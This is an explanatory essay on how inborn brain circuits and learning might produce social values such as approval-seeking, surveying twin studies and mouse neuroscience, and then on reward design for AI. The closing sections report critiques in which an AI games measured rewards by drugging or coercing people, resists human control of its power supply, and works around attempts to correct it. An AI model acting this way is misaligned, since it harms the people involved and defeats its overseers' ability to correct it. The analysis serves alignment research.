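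One participant in the discussion of Turner's essay pointed out that an innate detector could help the brain find a learned concept, which inborn circuits would then use, as in proxy matching. Alternatively, the detector could only issue reward, and the brain would learn whatever concepts help it get more. Shard theory relies on this second mechanism. The participant expected brains to use both.

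Pope also offers an explanation for why people still love their dogs after learning that dogs consist of cells. He thinks people always have more than one way of describing the world. Long before they hear about cells, they learn to recognise the same dog by sight, by its bark and by its name, and their affection spreads across all these descriptions. Learning about cells adds one more description, which they seldom use when they are with the dog.

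The theory is simple but makes few specific predictions. Almost any value could emerge from some combination of rewards and experience, so similar values in similar environments are easy to explain afterwards. The smile example also doesn't specify whether smiles are rewarding from birth. If they are, shard theory already includes a simple inborn social reward, and the disagreement with Byrnes is about how elaborate such rewards are. If smiles are rewarding only because they come before food and comfort, they have the same problem of fading as Nora's praise.

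### Keeping one's options open

Cannell offers a different explanation of why people converge on the same values, and he applies it to the fear of death. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he argues that the brain favours situations that leave it with many options. He calls this empowerment, a term that Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. A simplified definition is

E = max I(A; S′),

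where A is the series of actions an agent might take and S′ is the state of the world afterwards. I measures how much information the actions carry about that state, and the agent's empowerment is the largest value it can reach. In a world without chance, this equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about. Someone who can bring about eight different outcomes has an empowerment of 3 bits. A dead person can't affect which outcome occurs, so their empowerment is 0.

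Death is the worst outcome for an agent that wants to keep its options, because death removes all of them. No inborn circuit has to contain the concept of death. The agent can calculate this from whatever states its world model has learned to predict, which also avoids Turner's address problem. Cannell adds that inborn reactions to loud noises, fast movements and heights protect children before they know enough to plan. Byrnes agrees that people are probably not born with a fear of death itself.

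This explains why people plan to avoid death, but it explains less well why they dread it. A plan that ends in death gets a low score, as does one that ends in a long prison sentence, but a low score doesn't have to make the heart race. Some other process, such as a predictor trained on pain and danger, would have to link the thought of death to that bodily response.

Cannell explains status in the same way. Much of what a child can do depends on what its parents believe and want, so learning to influence their opinions gives the child more options. In his replies to Byrnes in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, he says that the status drive "is not truly innate at all" but learned very early. An infant learns to control its limbs because it seeks control over whatever matters to its future. Cannell thinks the same learning signal works the same way for the position of an arm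 and a belief in a parent's mind, so the infant tries to control both.

Byrnes doubts that an infant could calculate which actions will give it more options. Lock picks might help in a city and be useless weight on a mountain, so their value depends on where you will be later. Newborn bats flap their arms and newborn humans don't, although flapping is useless to both at that age. Byrnes infers that each species has inborn drives to practise the right movements. Cannell replies that a learner seeking control would behave differently in a bat's body than in a human's, and that simulated agents with this goal have learned to walk, run and glide.

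These simulations show that a general drive can produce specific skills, but not that infants have one. The drive would also be inborn, so Cannell's theory replaces many inborn triggers with one very general one. The theory also does not easily explain why some people choose death over disgrace, since they give up all their options to protect their standing. Cannell could say that standing began as a means to more options and then acquired value of its own, but this relies on the same process as Nora's praise.

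### Is the wish for approval inborn?

Byrnes distinguishes three reasons why people might do something useful: they have an inborn drive to do it, they have learned from experience that it benefits them, or they have worked out or heard from others that it will. His arguments in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* are much stronger against the third explanation of approval-seeking than against the second, learning from experience.

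Children's early craving for praise is unlikely to come from deliberate calculation, because two-year-olds don't plan their reputations. But they have had plenty of time in which they could have learned it. If someone feeds or comforts a baby ten times a day while speaking warmly, the baby has 3,650 chances in its first year to connect a pleased adult with food and touch. Early craving would be better evidence for an inborn trigger if it appeared before much of this experience, or in children whose caregivers rarely spoke warmly while feeding or comforting them.

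In a similar case, Byrnes would rather be secretly admired by Tom Hanks than by a useful official. This preference is strong evidence against conscious calculation and against the simplest form of Cannell's account, since a secret admirer adds no options. It is weaker evidence against acquired value. A lifetime of experience may have taught Byrnes that the approval of famous people brings benefits, and a learned feeling need not disappear because he knows about an exception. Byrnes concedes that people might learn that something tends to bring benefits without learning the exceptions. He still considers exceptions strong evidence for an inborn drive, but here they seem only moderate evidence.

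The drive's presence in every culture is weak evidence by itself for an inborn trigger. Shard theory also predicts a universal wish for approval, because every surviving child has depended on adults who could be pleased or annoyed. Byrnes's example of a useful learned habit, scratching an itch with one's fingernails, is universal too.

He puts more weight on the large differences between individuals in the same culture, though he admits that useful learned habits can vary too. These differences do suggest that something inborn varies, but it might be earlier in the chain. If Nora had a brother who got half as much pleasure from hugs, he would end up valuing the top reading group at 0.36 instead of 0.73. He would care half as much about rank as Nora does, even if neither of them had an inborn circuit for rank or approval.

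Byrnes also gives an evolutionary reason for an inborn reward for approval. People defer to and help those they admire, and as he understands it, the most admired hunter-gatherers tended to become leaders, eat better and have more children. Many of these benefits come years later, too late for trial and error to connect them with a particular act. An inborn reward for approval would solve that problem, but so would a learned link between praise and comfort, if parents reliably paired the two. The argument therefore shows that an inborn reward would be useful, but not that it evolved.

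These points make an inborn contribution to abstract values more likely than not. The best evidence is that people keep wanting approval even after many compliments that lead to nothing, but researchers would have to measure how quickly learned values of this kind fade before relying on this evidence.

### What twin studies show

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that shard theory revives the blank slate. He pointed out that even the strictest behaviourists accepted a few inborn rewards, such as sweetness, so a theory can include some and still be a blank-slate theory. He thought that if general learning built nearly all values, genetic differences should have little influence on them, and that influence should shrink with age.

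Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with differences in their genes. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins, the simplest estimates are

A = 2(r₁ − r₂), C = 2r₂ − r₁, E = 1 − r₁.

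A is the contribution of genes whose effects add up, C is the contribution of the family environment the twins share, and E is everything else, including measurement error.

Miller cites a 2015 analysis that combined 2,748 papers, 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 49 percent, and the shared family environment typically had little effect. Few of those traits come close to a wish for approval. A closer measure appears in *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden*, which compared 423 identical and 408 fraternal pairs. Its Reward Dependence scale concerns warmth, attachment and responsiveness to other people. The researchers fitted a fuller model, whose estimates are close to those of the simple formulas for the first three traits below but very different for Persistence:

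| Trait | r₁ | r₂ | A | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Dependence | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Cooperativeness | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Self-directedness | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Persistence | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.48 |

The genetic estimate for Reward Dependence is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.53, and the scale doesn't measure concern for rank. Another indirect clue comes from a questionnaire scale designed to identify people who give socially desirable answers. *Missing compared to what?*, a critical review of heritability research, reports that an earlier twin analysis found a significant genetic component in scores on this scale, as it did for extraversion and neuroticism, and no sign of a shared family environment effect.

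For Persistence, the simple formulas would give an A of 0.90 and a C of −0.34, but a contribution can't be negative. Byrnes explains in *Heritability* that the formulas can give this result when genes act in combination. Fraternal twins share about half of their varying genes but only about a quarter of the pairs of those genes, so they resemble each other less than the formulas assume.

Pope was surprised that Miller had read shard theory as a blank-slate theory. He expected genes to explain roughly half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. He said the theory concerns how genes influence values and predicts no particular heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism.

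Miller had also objected that by Turner's reasoning the genome could not build a spine or a retina, because it cannot "scan" those either. This misses Turner's point, because a circuit that responds to fraud has to connect to a concept the individual has learned, and building a spine requires no such connection.

Byrnes answered the argument about age by saying that learning can increase heritability as people get older, because they gradually find the ways of living that suit their inborn rewards. Suppose Alice's inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but she has a sheltered childhood and doesn't encounter them. Her genes will affect her politics only once she has read more widely and met more people. Byrnes added that inborn rewards also change during development, as sex drive does at puberty.

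### Why heritability doesn't reveal the mechanism

Genes also explain differences in behaviours that are too recent for natural selection to have acted on them directly. *The winding roads to adulthood*, a twin study of young adults, estimated heritability at 51 percent for media use and 53 percent for environmental concerns, though the genome presumably contains no detector for television or climate policy. Conversely, Byrnes points out that number of arms depends heavily on genes but has low heritability, because most of the differences come from accidents. An inborn approval circuit that was equally strong in everyone would likewise contribute nothing to heritability.

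A gene can even influence a person through other people's behaviour. Byrnes repeats an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks, who imagined a society that despises and neglects red-haired children. These children might grow up with low test scores, and genes for red hair would then look like genes that affect intelligence. Similarly, if adults praise pretty children more, genes for looks could affect how much people care about praise.

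Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, give an example of a single genetic influence on many values. They combined the effects of many genetic variants into a score for neuroticism, the tendency towards anxiety and low mood. They compared this score with a standard model that arranges values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. The score's relationship to the values rose and fell in a wave around the circle. A general difference in temperament could produce this pattern by making some goals more attractive and others less so, without a separate inborn trigger for each value.

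Byrnes nevertheless cites heritability as evidence against Cannell's view. If people sought status only because it is useful, he argues, it would be odd for the strength of the desire to depend on their genes but little on their family or, as far as he knows, their intelligence. In a comment on *Social drives 2*, he likewise prefers to explain differences in adult personality by the strength of inborn drives rather than by childhood. Cannell replies that genes could set the balance between curiosity and the desire for control, or the timing of development, and so change how much status a child learns to want. Given this possibility, heritability alone does not establish an inborn status drive, though Cannell's explanation still needs evidence of its own.

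The small effect of the shared family environment is evidence against the idea that differences in how parents give praise explain why some adults care more about rank. It is compatible with shard theory, because an experience that every child has cannot make children differ, however much it teaches them, so a twin study would not detect its effect.

### What cultures share

Comparisons between cultures can also miss the effects of experience, because some experiences are universal. They are most informative when people differ. In the 1960s, a team of anthropologists and psychologists tested people in 16 societies on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari were not fooled. The researchers suggested that growing up among square corners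 produces the illusion. Children already differed between societies, so even an early and seemingly basic reaction can depend on experience.

Nobody has reported a comparable society in which people are indifferent to what others think of them. Societies differ in what earns respect. Byrnes treats these differences as a sign of learned norms, and thinks an inborn drive underlies all of them. Heyes argues for a larger role for culture in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*. She rejects the prevailing theory that people inherit mechanisms specialised for handling rules, and argues that cultural evolution explains the evidence better. She defines norms by behaviour, such as complying, enforcing and commenting, so researchers can study them without assuming that anyone has an inborn concept of a rule.

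In *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions*, Sznycer (2019) reviews evidence for the opposite view. He extends the evolutionary account of pride to shame, which limits the damage when others learn something that makes them value a person less. Guilt helps people repair the harm they do by giving too little weight to someone who matters to them. If shame works this way, its strength should closely follow how much less an audience would value the person, wherever the audience lives.

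Such a match would show that shame is well adjusted to other people's opinions, but people could learn the adjustment. A child in any society sees which acts make adults cold or angry, and could come to feel worse about the acts that provoke the strongest reactions. To separate the two explanations, researchers need cases where approval and its usual benefits come apart. If the wish for approval is purely learned, then:

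- Children whose caregivers give comfort but little praise should care less about praise than other children do.
- Where adults tease or punish children who stand out, those children should come to dislike public praise, even from people they love.
- Praise that never leads to anything should lose its appeal, and it should do so at about the same rate as other learned cues.
- Shame should be weak when people learn that an audience thinks less of them but have never suffered from that kind of disapproval.

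An inborn drive could also produce weaker versions of these results, because learning affects how people recognise approval and what they expect from it. The first prediction would be the most revealing if comfort and praise could vary independently, but in ordinary families they usually come together, and severely neglected children have lacked both.

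## What brain research shows so far

Steven Byrnes's explanation of social feelings relies on several brain parts that nobody has yet observed working together. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes that the superior colliculus recognises simple visual patterns, the amygdala learns to predict inborn reactions, and the brainstem directs attention and adjusts learning speed. Circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem then turn the result into reward. Studies of mice, birds and flies support some of these steps individually.

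### Counting cell types in the mouse brain

If the genome specifies elaborate steering circuits and leaves the cortex to learn, the steering regions should contain an unusually wide variety of cell types. A collection of special-purpose circuits probably needs many types, while a learning area can repeat a few types many times.

Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, tried to count every cell type. They took tissue from 92 locations in the brains of 55 mice and measured which genes were active in about 4.4 million cell nuclei. A program split the nuclei into smaller and smaller groups, and stopped when it could no longer find at least three genes that clearly separated one group from another. It ended with 4,998 groups, 97 percent of which consisted of neurons.

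To locate the clusters, the researchers cut half of another mouse's brain into thin slices and measured gene activity on a layer of beads, each about as wide as a cell. For each brain structure, they counted how many clusters it took to account for 95 percent of the beads. The number was highest in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, which belong to the hindbrain.

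A second census allows a rough estimate of the share. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, sorted about four million cells into 5,322 clusters and 338 broader subclasses:

| Group of cells | Clusters | Subclasses |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothalamus, with nearby parts of the amygdala and pallidum | 1,404 | 73 |
| Midbrain and hindbrain, mainly excitatory | 1,431 | 84 |
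| Midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, inhibitory | 1,040 | 75 |
| Cortex and hippocampus, excitatory | 517 | 38 |
| Cortex, striatum and pallidum, inhibitory | 1,051 | 52 |
| Thalamus and a small neighbouring region, excitatory | 148 | 10 |

The first three rows contain 73 percent of all clusters and 69 percent of all subclasses. These figures are a little too high because the first row includes some cells from outside the hypothalamus and overlaps with the fifth. Without the overlap, the share of clusters would be about 65 percent, so two-thirds is a reasonable estimate. The researchers sampled far more cells from the cortex, which is also much larger, so heavier sampling of the regions in these three rows doesn't explain the result.

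In *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) used the same clusters to label cells in images of whole brain slices. They looked at each cell's 50 nearest neighbours and found a more varied mix of neurons in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain than elsewhere. The variety in these regions therefore comes partly from different kinds of neuron lying close together, and not only from many small compartments that each have their own cells.

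The cell type counts are uncertain. Yao and colleagues warn that some clusters may not be true cell types, and that their study may have missed types in the midbrain and hindbrain, where cells are easily damaged during preparation. Langlieb and colleagues add that some clusters may change with an animal's experiences in adulthood.

Even an exact count of cell types would not prove that the brain has an elaborate inborn steering subsystem. The same regions also control breathing, heartbeat, posture and body temperature, which may need many specialised cells that have nothing to do with reward. Gene activity doesn't show what makes a neuron fire. The smaller variety of cell types in the cortex doesn't show that it learns from scratch either, because inborn knowledge could lie in the connections between a few common types.

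Researchers also draw different conclusions about evolution from the variety. In Asterisk, Marblestone takes it as a sign that much of evolution's innovation occurred in the steering subsystem. Yao and colleagues suspect that these regions are ancient and have changed little, while the cortex diversified faster. If they are right, findings about the mouse hypothalamus are more likely to apply to people, but any social drive that people have and mice lack becomes harder to explain.

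There is less evidence from primates. *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* covers only small parts of the hypothalamus and brainstem, so it cannot show whether monkeys have the same pattern. Langlieb and colleagues link mouse cells to people indirectly, by checking which of the cells use genes that human studies associate with various conditions. For autism, two types of neuron stood out: one in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, which helps control social interaction, and one in a midbrain area that processes sound. This fits Byrnes's suggestion that autism involves unusually strong reactions to voices and other social signals, but two cell types are weak support for it.

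### A circuit for loneliness

Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified a steering circuit for one social need. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (2025), Liu, Rahman and colleagues separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days and then reunited them for ten minutes. The longer the mice had been alone, the more time they spent interacting. An hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days. This rebound varied greatly among six strains of mice, as one would expect if genes influence the strength of the drive.

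The researchers used a miniature microscope to record neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus. One set was active while a mouse was alone and fell silent when its companion returned. Another set did the reverse. The researchers then made these neurons sensitive to light, so that they could switch them on or off:

| Neurons | What the researchers did | What the mice did |
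|---|---|---|
| Isolation neurons | switched them on in mice that lived in a group | sought more contact |
| Isolation neurons | switched them on before a reunion | sought more contact afterwards, and more still after longer stimulation |
| Isolation neurons | switched them on in one chamber only | avoided that chamber |
| Isolation neurons | switched them off before or during a reunion | sought less contact |
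| Reunion neurons | switched them on after isolation | sought less contact |
| Reunion neurons | switched them on in one chamber only | preferred that chamber |
| Reunion neurons | switched them off during a reunion | behaved much as before |

The last result is surprising if reunion neurons are what satisfies the need. The researchers suggest that they did not reach all of these neurons, or that the brain has other ways of registering company.

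Reunion neurons connect directly to isolation neurons and probably inhibit them. Byrnes expects a similar arrangement between the two opposed groups behind his friend-or-enemy variable. Reunion neurons also connect to a midbrain area that supplies dopamine to the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. Dopamine rose there when the mice met again. There is good evidence in mice, then, that a hypothalamic circuit can make company rewarding and isolation unpleasant.

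A simple signal, touch, drives the circuit. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider were as eager for contact afterwards as mice that had been completely alone. Blind mice and mice that could not detect pheromones (chemical signals from other animals) behaved normally. But when a drug dulled mice's sense of touch, they took longer to satisfy their need for company. Running 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth reduced this need even though no other mouse was there. In recordings, soft touch inhibited more than 90 percent of the isolation neurons and excited about 35 percent of the reunion neurons.

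Touch has inborn sensors, so this part of the circuit works without any learned concept. Learning may contribute too. The neurons responded differently to a strange female than to a returning sister, and the isolation neurons receive connections from parts of the cortex and hippocampus. Learned information could therefore reach the circuit, but the experiments do not show what these connections carry. A familiar smell or touch might be enough to distinguish a sister from a stranger.

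It is uncertain how much of this applies to people. The study used only females, because males that have lived alone tend to fight or mate when they meet another mouse. In *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior*, Zhao, Chae and colleagues (2025) report effects that depend on sex and context. Even among mice, one of the two strains that Dulac's team studied most closely showed no preference for the cloth tunnel. People can take comfort from a phone call, which involves no touch. If people have a similar circuit, something must connect it to words and voices, and a learned predictor trained on touch could make that connection.

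### Neurons that respond to other animals' fights

Byrnes's theory also requires steering circuits to react to what is happening to somebody else. The closest known example in the hypothalamus comes from Nirao Shah's laboratory at Stanford. Yang, Bayless and colleagues (2023), in *Hypothalamic neurons that mirror aggression*, studied a region where Shah's team had already found cells that trigger attacks. According to Stanford Medicine (2023), the researchers put a male mouse into another male's cage, which reliably starts a fight, and let a third mouse watch through a transparent divider. Nearly the same set of neurons was active in fighters and watchers. These neurons responded to smell in the fighters and to sight in the watchers.

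These cells also cause aggression, as The Scientist's *Mouse Brain Cells Activate When They Witness a Fight* reports. Shah's team had linked a group of only about 4,000 cells to aggression, and activating them makes a male mouse attack even a glove or a mirror, according to Popular Science's *Scientists know how to make mice angry*. *Social Control of Hypothalamus-Mediated Male Aggression* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2017) found that the effect depends on the situation. Activating the cells made males that lived alone attack in their own cage, but males that lived with others did not attack as intruders in another mouse's cage unless the researchers had disabled their ability to detect chemical signals.

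The finding shows that seeing what other animals do can affect a steering circuit. It fits less well with the rest of Byrnes's mechanism, which requires the brain to distinguish a signal for another individual's feeling from a signal for its own. If the same neurons fire in both cases, some other activity must distinguish them. The neurons might also be preparing the watching animal to fight rather than representing any animal's anger. Either an innate detector of fighting movements or a learned predictor could activate them.

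This region's role in aggression seems to extend well beyond mice. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* reviews experiments in which electrical stimulation of the medial hypothalamus produced aggressive behaviour in cats, rats, chickens and monkeys. These experiments make a similar role in people likely, but they do not show that human neurons there respond to watching a fight.

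Rats also sometimes help each other. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats chose the arm of a maze that benefited another rat, and others in which rats freed a trapped companion only when they were on friendly terms with it. He admits that both results could be explained without his compassion circuit, since rats might find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. He knows of no good evidence on whether rats will plan to harm a rat they hate, so the spiteful half of the circuit has even less support from rodent studies.

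### Rank in the cortex and hypothalamus

Rank is a better test than touch or fighting, because a mouse's rank depends partly on its history with particular rivals. In *Cortical ensembles orchestrate social competition through hypothalamic outputs* (2022), Nancy Padilla-Coreano and colleagues recorded neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, while mice competed for rewards. Activity there predicted each mouse's rank and its success in the competition. Cells that connect this area to the lateral hypothalamus promoted dominant behaviour.

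This is evidence for a connection from the learning subsystem to the steering subsystem that affects status. The connection seems to help a mouse act dominant, but the experiment did not test whether high rank is rewarding. To make a mouse enjoy its rank, a predictor would need an inborn signal to learn from and an output that leads to reward. Mice also establish rank through contests with animals they can see and smell, so we can learn little from the result about the respect of an absent scientist.

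### Reward for matching a remembered song

Songbirds provide the clearest evidence that a brain can base reward on something it has learned. According to Asterisk, a young bird listens to an experienced singer, memorises the song and practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to whether the note it has just sung is closer to the remembered song or further from it. The genome can't contain this song, because it depends on which singer the bird heard.

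When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, so the bird performs its song without trying to correct it. Its reward therefore depends on its memory of the tutor's song, the sound it has just made and the social situation. Marblestone thinks the bird first trains something like one of Byrnes's learned predictors to judge how well its song matches the tutor's, and then uses that judgement to train its singing.

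This answers one general objection to Byrnes, that a reward system could not use learned content at all, but it helps less with Turner's address problem. A tutor's song always arrives as sound during a sensitive period, so the genome could reserve a place to store it and connect that place to the dopamine neurons in advance. The bird then only has to compare two sounds. Nothing similar determines where a person will store the concept of an insult.

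Fruit flies provide evidence for another part of the theory, Byrnes's proposal that the human brain has hundreds or thousands of learned predictors, each with its own inborn correction signal. Asterisk reports that flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which respond to different combinations of bodily states and outside cues. Each kind sends signals to its own compartments of the mushroom body, a structure that learns associations. A brain can therefore learn from many signals in parallel instead of relying on a single reward. But flies have nothing like a human world model, and 20 kinds of signal are far fewer than Byrnes proposes.

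Laughter may be an example in mammals. Byrnes thinks a hypothalamic circuit triggers laughter when an animal detects slight danger but is basically safe, as in a play fight. A predictor could then extend the reaction to jokes. According to Asterisk, researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats. Tickling, like soft touch, reaches such a circuit through the skin, so the experiments support the inborn reaction but don't test whether it extends to jokes.

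### Why the human evidence is missing

Nobody has shown a circuit in the human brain that produces reward in response to a learned social concept. One reason is the size of the cell groups involved. A standard brain scan divides the brain into cubes two or three millimetres wide, each containing tens of thousands of neurons or more. The group that makes mice aggressive would take up a small part of one cube. Even if the human version is much larger, opposed groups may lie side by side, as the isolation and reunion neurons do in mice. A scan would then combine their activity and could miss a switch from one to the other.

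The brainstem is also hard to scan because it moves slightly with every heartbeat, and large blood vessels and air-filled spaces near the base of the brain disturb the signal. Scans track changes in blood oxygen, which take several seconds, whereas Byrnes's empathetic simulations last a fraction of a second. Electrodes are fast and precise enough, but surgeons place them in people only for medical reasons and seldom in these regions.

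A human brain scan could show that the hypothalamus becomes more active when someone receives a compliment, but not whether it produced the pleasure or only adjusted the heartbeat afterwards. In mice, researchers can settle such questions by switching neurons in the hypothalamus on and off.

### Tracing a face detector and mapping the wiring

Marblestone told Patel that one obstacle to testing the theory is academic, because it is hard to say what the exact next experiment should be or how a graduate student would publish it. Byrnes has suggested at least one experiment, which is to search for the cells behind the social attention reflex:

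1. Find an innate detector for other members of the species, such as the one that may lie behind newborns' preference for faces.
2. Trace where its neurons send their signals.
3. Treat each target as a candidate for the reflex and study the candidates one by one.

Byrnes expects the detector to be in the superior colliculus, but he isn't certain and thinks a neighbouring cell group might do some or all of the detecting. He guesses that the reflex is somewhere in the hypothalamus.

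His theory implies several tests for the right candidate. It should respond to a voice or a touch as well as a face, and when the animal expects a companion that has not yet appeared. Activating it should briefly draw attention away from the animal's own body. If researchers silence it, the animal should stop reacting to a companion's distress but still react normally to its own pain. A candidate that failed these tests would not be the reflex, and if every target of several detectors failed, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

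A connectome, a map of every connection in a brain, would make the search much faster. Byrnes thinks a complete mouse connectome is possible within years rather than decades, and that a primate or even a human one could follow with enough funding. Researchers could look for neurons that receive signals from the brain's areas for bodily feelings and send their output to the hypothalamus, with a return connection that corrects them. They could then check whether cells connected to a face detector could block or release that output, as the proposed gate requires.

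A map of the mouse brain would be enough to test whether this arrangement exists in a mammal. A primate map would be more informative about people, since monkeys, like people, rely heavily on sight and track complicated relationships. Marblestone suggests in Asterisk that researchers compare the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts, which could link differences in wiring to differences in behaviour.

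Researchers cannot tell what a signal means from the brain's wiring alone. A connection from the cortex to the hypothalamus might carry a prediction of someone else's anger or an instruction to raise blood pressure. To find out which, researchers would have to record from the connection while an animal learned about a new companion, then block the correction signal and see whether the animal still came to react to that companion's feelings.

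## Connecting reward to human concepts in artificial systems

Engineers can inspect every connection in an artificial network, which neuroscientists can't do with a human brain, but writing a reward that responds to a human concept is still difficult. A program can add a point when a robot's chemical sensor detects sugar, but nobody can write a similar check for human flourishing, because flourishing has no characteristic pattern in the sensor data. The robot may learn a concept of flourishing, but as with Turner's tree-valuing AI, the engineers can't know in advance where in the network that concept will be.

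Machine learning researchers have mostly kept their training signals simple. Marblestone told Patel that the field likes mathematically simple ones, such as predicting the next word. He suspects that evolution wrote something more like a large program, with different signals for different brain areas and stages of development. Engineers who want a reward to track a human concept have four main ways to supply it, each of which produces a number that training tries to raise:

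| Source of the reward | What goes in | Where the concept comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | readings such as heart rate or battery charge | the designers, who choose readings that usually go with it |
| Reward model | an AI's answer | people who compared earlier answers |
| Language-model judge | an AI's answer and written criteria | the judge's own training on text |
| Probe | a network's internal activity | the network, plus labels that show which activity matters |

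### Rewards computed from measurements

In 2022 Yann LeCun proposed an AI with a module called the "intrinsic cost". The module returns a single number that measures the AI's current discomfort, which the AI tries to keep low over the long run. A second module, the critic, learns to predict future costs so that the AI can compare plans. LeCun suggested that a robot's cost should fall when the robot has plenty of energy or perceives joy in people nearby, and rise when the robot is close to a fire. He wanted the intrinsic cost module to be immutable so that the AI's behaviour could not drift.

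Battery charge is as easy to measure as sugar, but joy in a nearby person is much harder, and LeCun gave no code for it. In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Byrnes tried to fill this gap. In his version, people watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether a human is praising the robot and whether a human is in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, with pain weighted negatively. Engineers then freeze this network and put it in the cost module.

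Byrnes describes a situation that would get a nearly perfect score. A robot straps people into beds and keeps them so heavily drugged that they thank it all day. There is company, joy and praise, and nobody is in pain. He doesn't claim that an AI would necessarily do this, but he sees two things that could go wrong. The frozen network has to score scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to predict the cost of plans unlike any the AI has tried. An AI that searches for low costs will tend to find the mistakes in both. For example, it might edit a film of happy people until some odd texture produces an extremely good score.

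LeCun's version has a further problem because its fixed module receives input from the AI's perception module and world model. If further learning changes how those parts represent a smiling face, the fixed module will respond incorrectly, as a gosling's frozen predictor might. Engineers could freeze perception too, but then the AI's understanding of people would stop improving. Byrnes's version avoids the problem by using video frames.

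Rewards based on easy measurements also cause problems. Byrnes points out that a robot with a drive to stay charged has a reason to stop people from controlling its power supply. Pain and curiosity, which LeCun also included, give the robot similar reasons to seek control.

David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) propose a more flexible set of measurements in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences in the world, such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels or a user's report that a cake was tasty. They criticise rewards based on "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action without seeing what it leads to, because an AI trained this way cannot discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. "Grounded" here refers to the source of a reward, not to the meaning of a symbol as in Harnad's work.

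In their sketch, a neural network chooses and combines measurements to suit the user's goal. If someone asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction then serves as a signal for adjusting the combination. Byrnes interprets the proposal roughly as

r = c₁m₁ + c₂m₂ + … + cₙmₙ,

where each m is a measurement and each c is a weight that a second learning process adjusts according to the user's feedback.

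He objects in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that an AI can raise the measurements without achieving the goal. It could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to increase their sleep or bribe whoever runs the Spanish exam. Choosing better weights doesn't help if every combination rewards some harmful behaviour. People exploit their own inborn rewards in a milder way with artificial sweeteners, which activate the taste circuit without providing sugar.

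Silver and Sutton argue that people can correct a bad reward by trial and error, so a system that makes paperclips would change course when people became concerned, long before it had used up the Earth's resources. They also say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". On a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver similarly described a system that notices human distress and adapts, though he did not claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that signs of distress are one more measurement, and that an AI could get a better reading by coercing or altering the person. An AI that plans well enough would also anticipate attempts to correct it and work around them.

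A defender could answer that an AI forms its habits while it is still weak. Its early attempts at coercion would fail and bring complaints, so it might learn to avoid coercion and keep avoiding it after becoming capable of it. Byrnes himself notes that learned values can override reward. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug, although their inborn circuits would reward them for taking it. But engineers can't rely on learned values always departing from reward in the ways they would like. Byrnes argues convincingly that these measurements do not specify human well-being. His critique is less conclusive about what an AI trained on them would do, because both proposals leave out most of the details.

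### Reward models trained on human ratings

Engineers can avoid choosing measurements by asking people which behaviour they prefer. They then train a network, called a reward model, to predict those preferences and score an AI's behaviour in place of a human judge. Paul Christiano helped develop this method at OpenAI in 2017, and by 2022 developers were using it to train language models to follow instructions.

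People typically see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Call the chosen answer A and the other one B. The reward model gives them scores r_A and r_B, and training reduces the loss

L = −log σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

The function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability that a person would choose A. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, this probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, so training makes a larger correction. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, because the loss depends only on the difference. The model therefore learns which of two answers people prefer, but not whether either is good.

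This is very similar to how the spider predictor learns. Suppose that an answer's score is the sum of w × z over its features, where z is the strength of a feature and w is its weight. The step that reduces the loss is then

Δw = η(1 − p)(z_A − z_B),

where p is the predicted probability that people choose A. The number 1, which records that somebody did choose A, takes the place of the inborn signal. A feature that is equally strong in both answers gets no credit.

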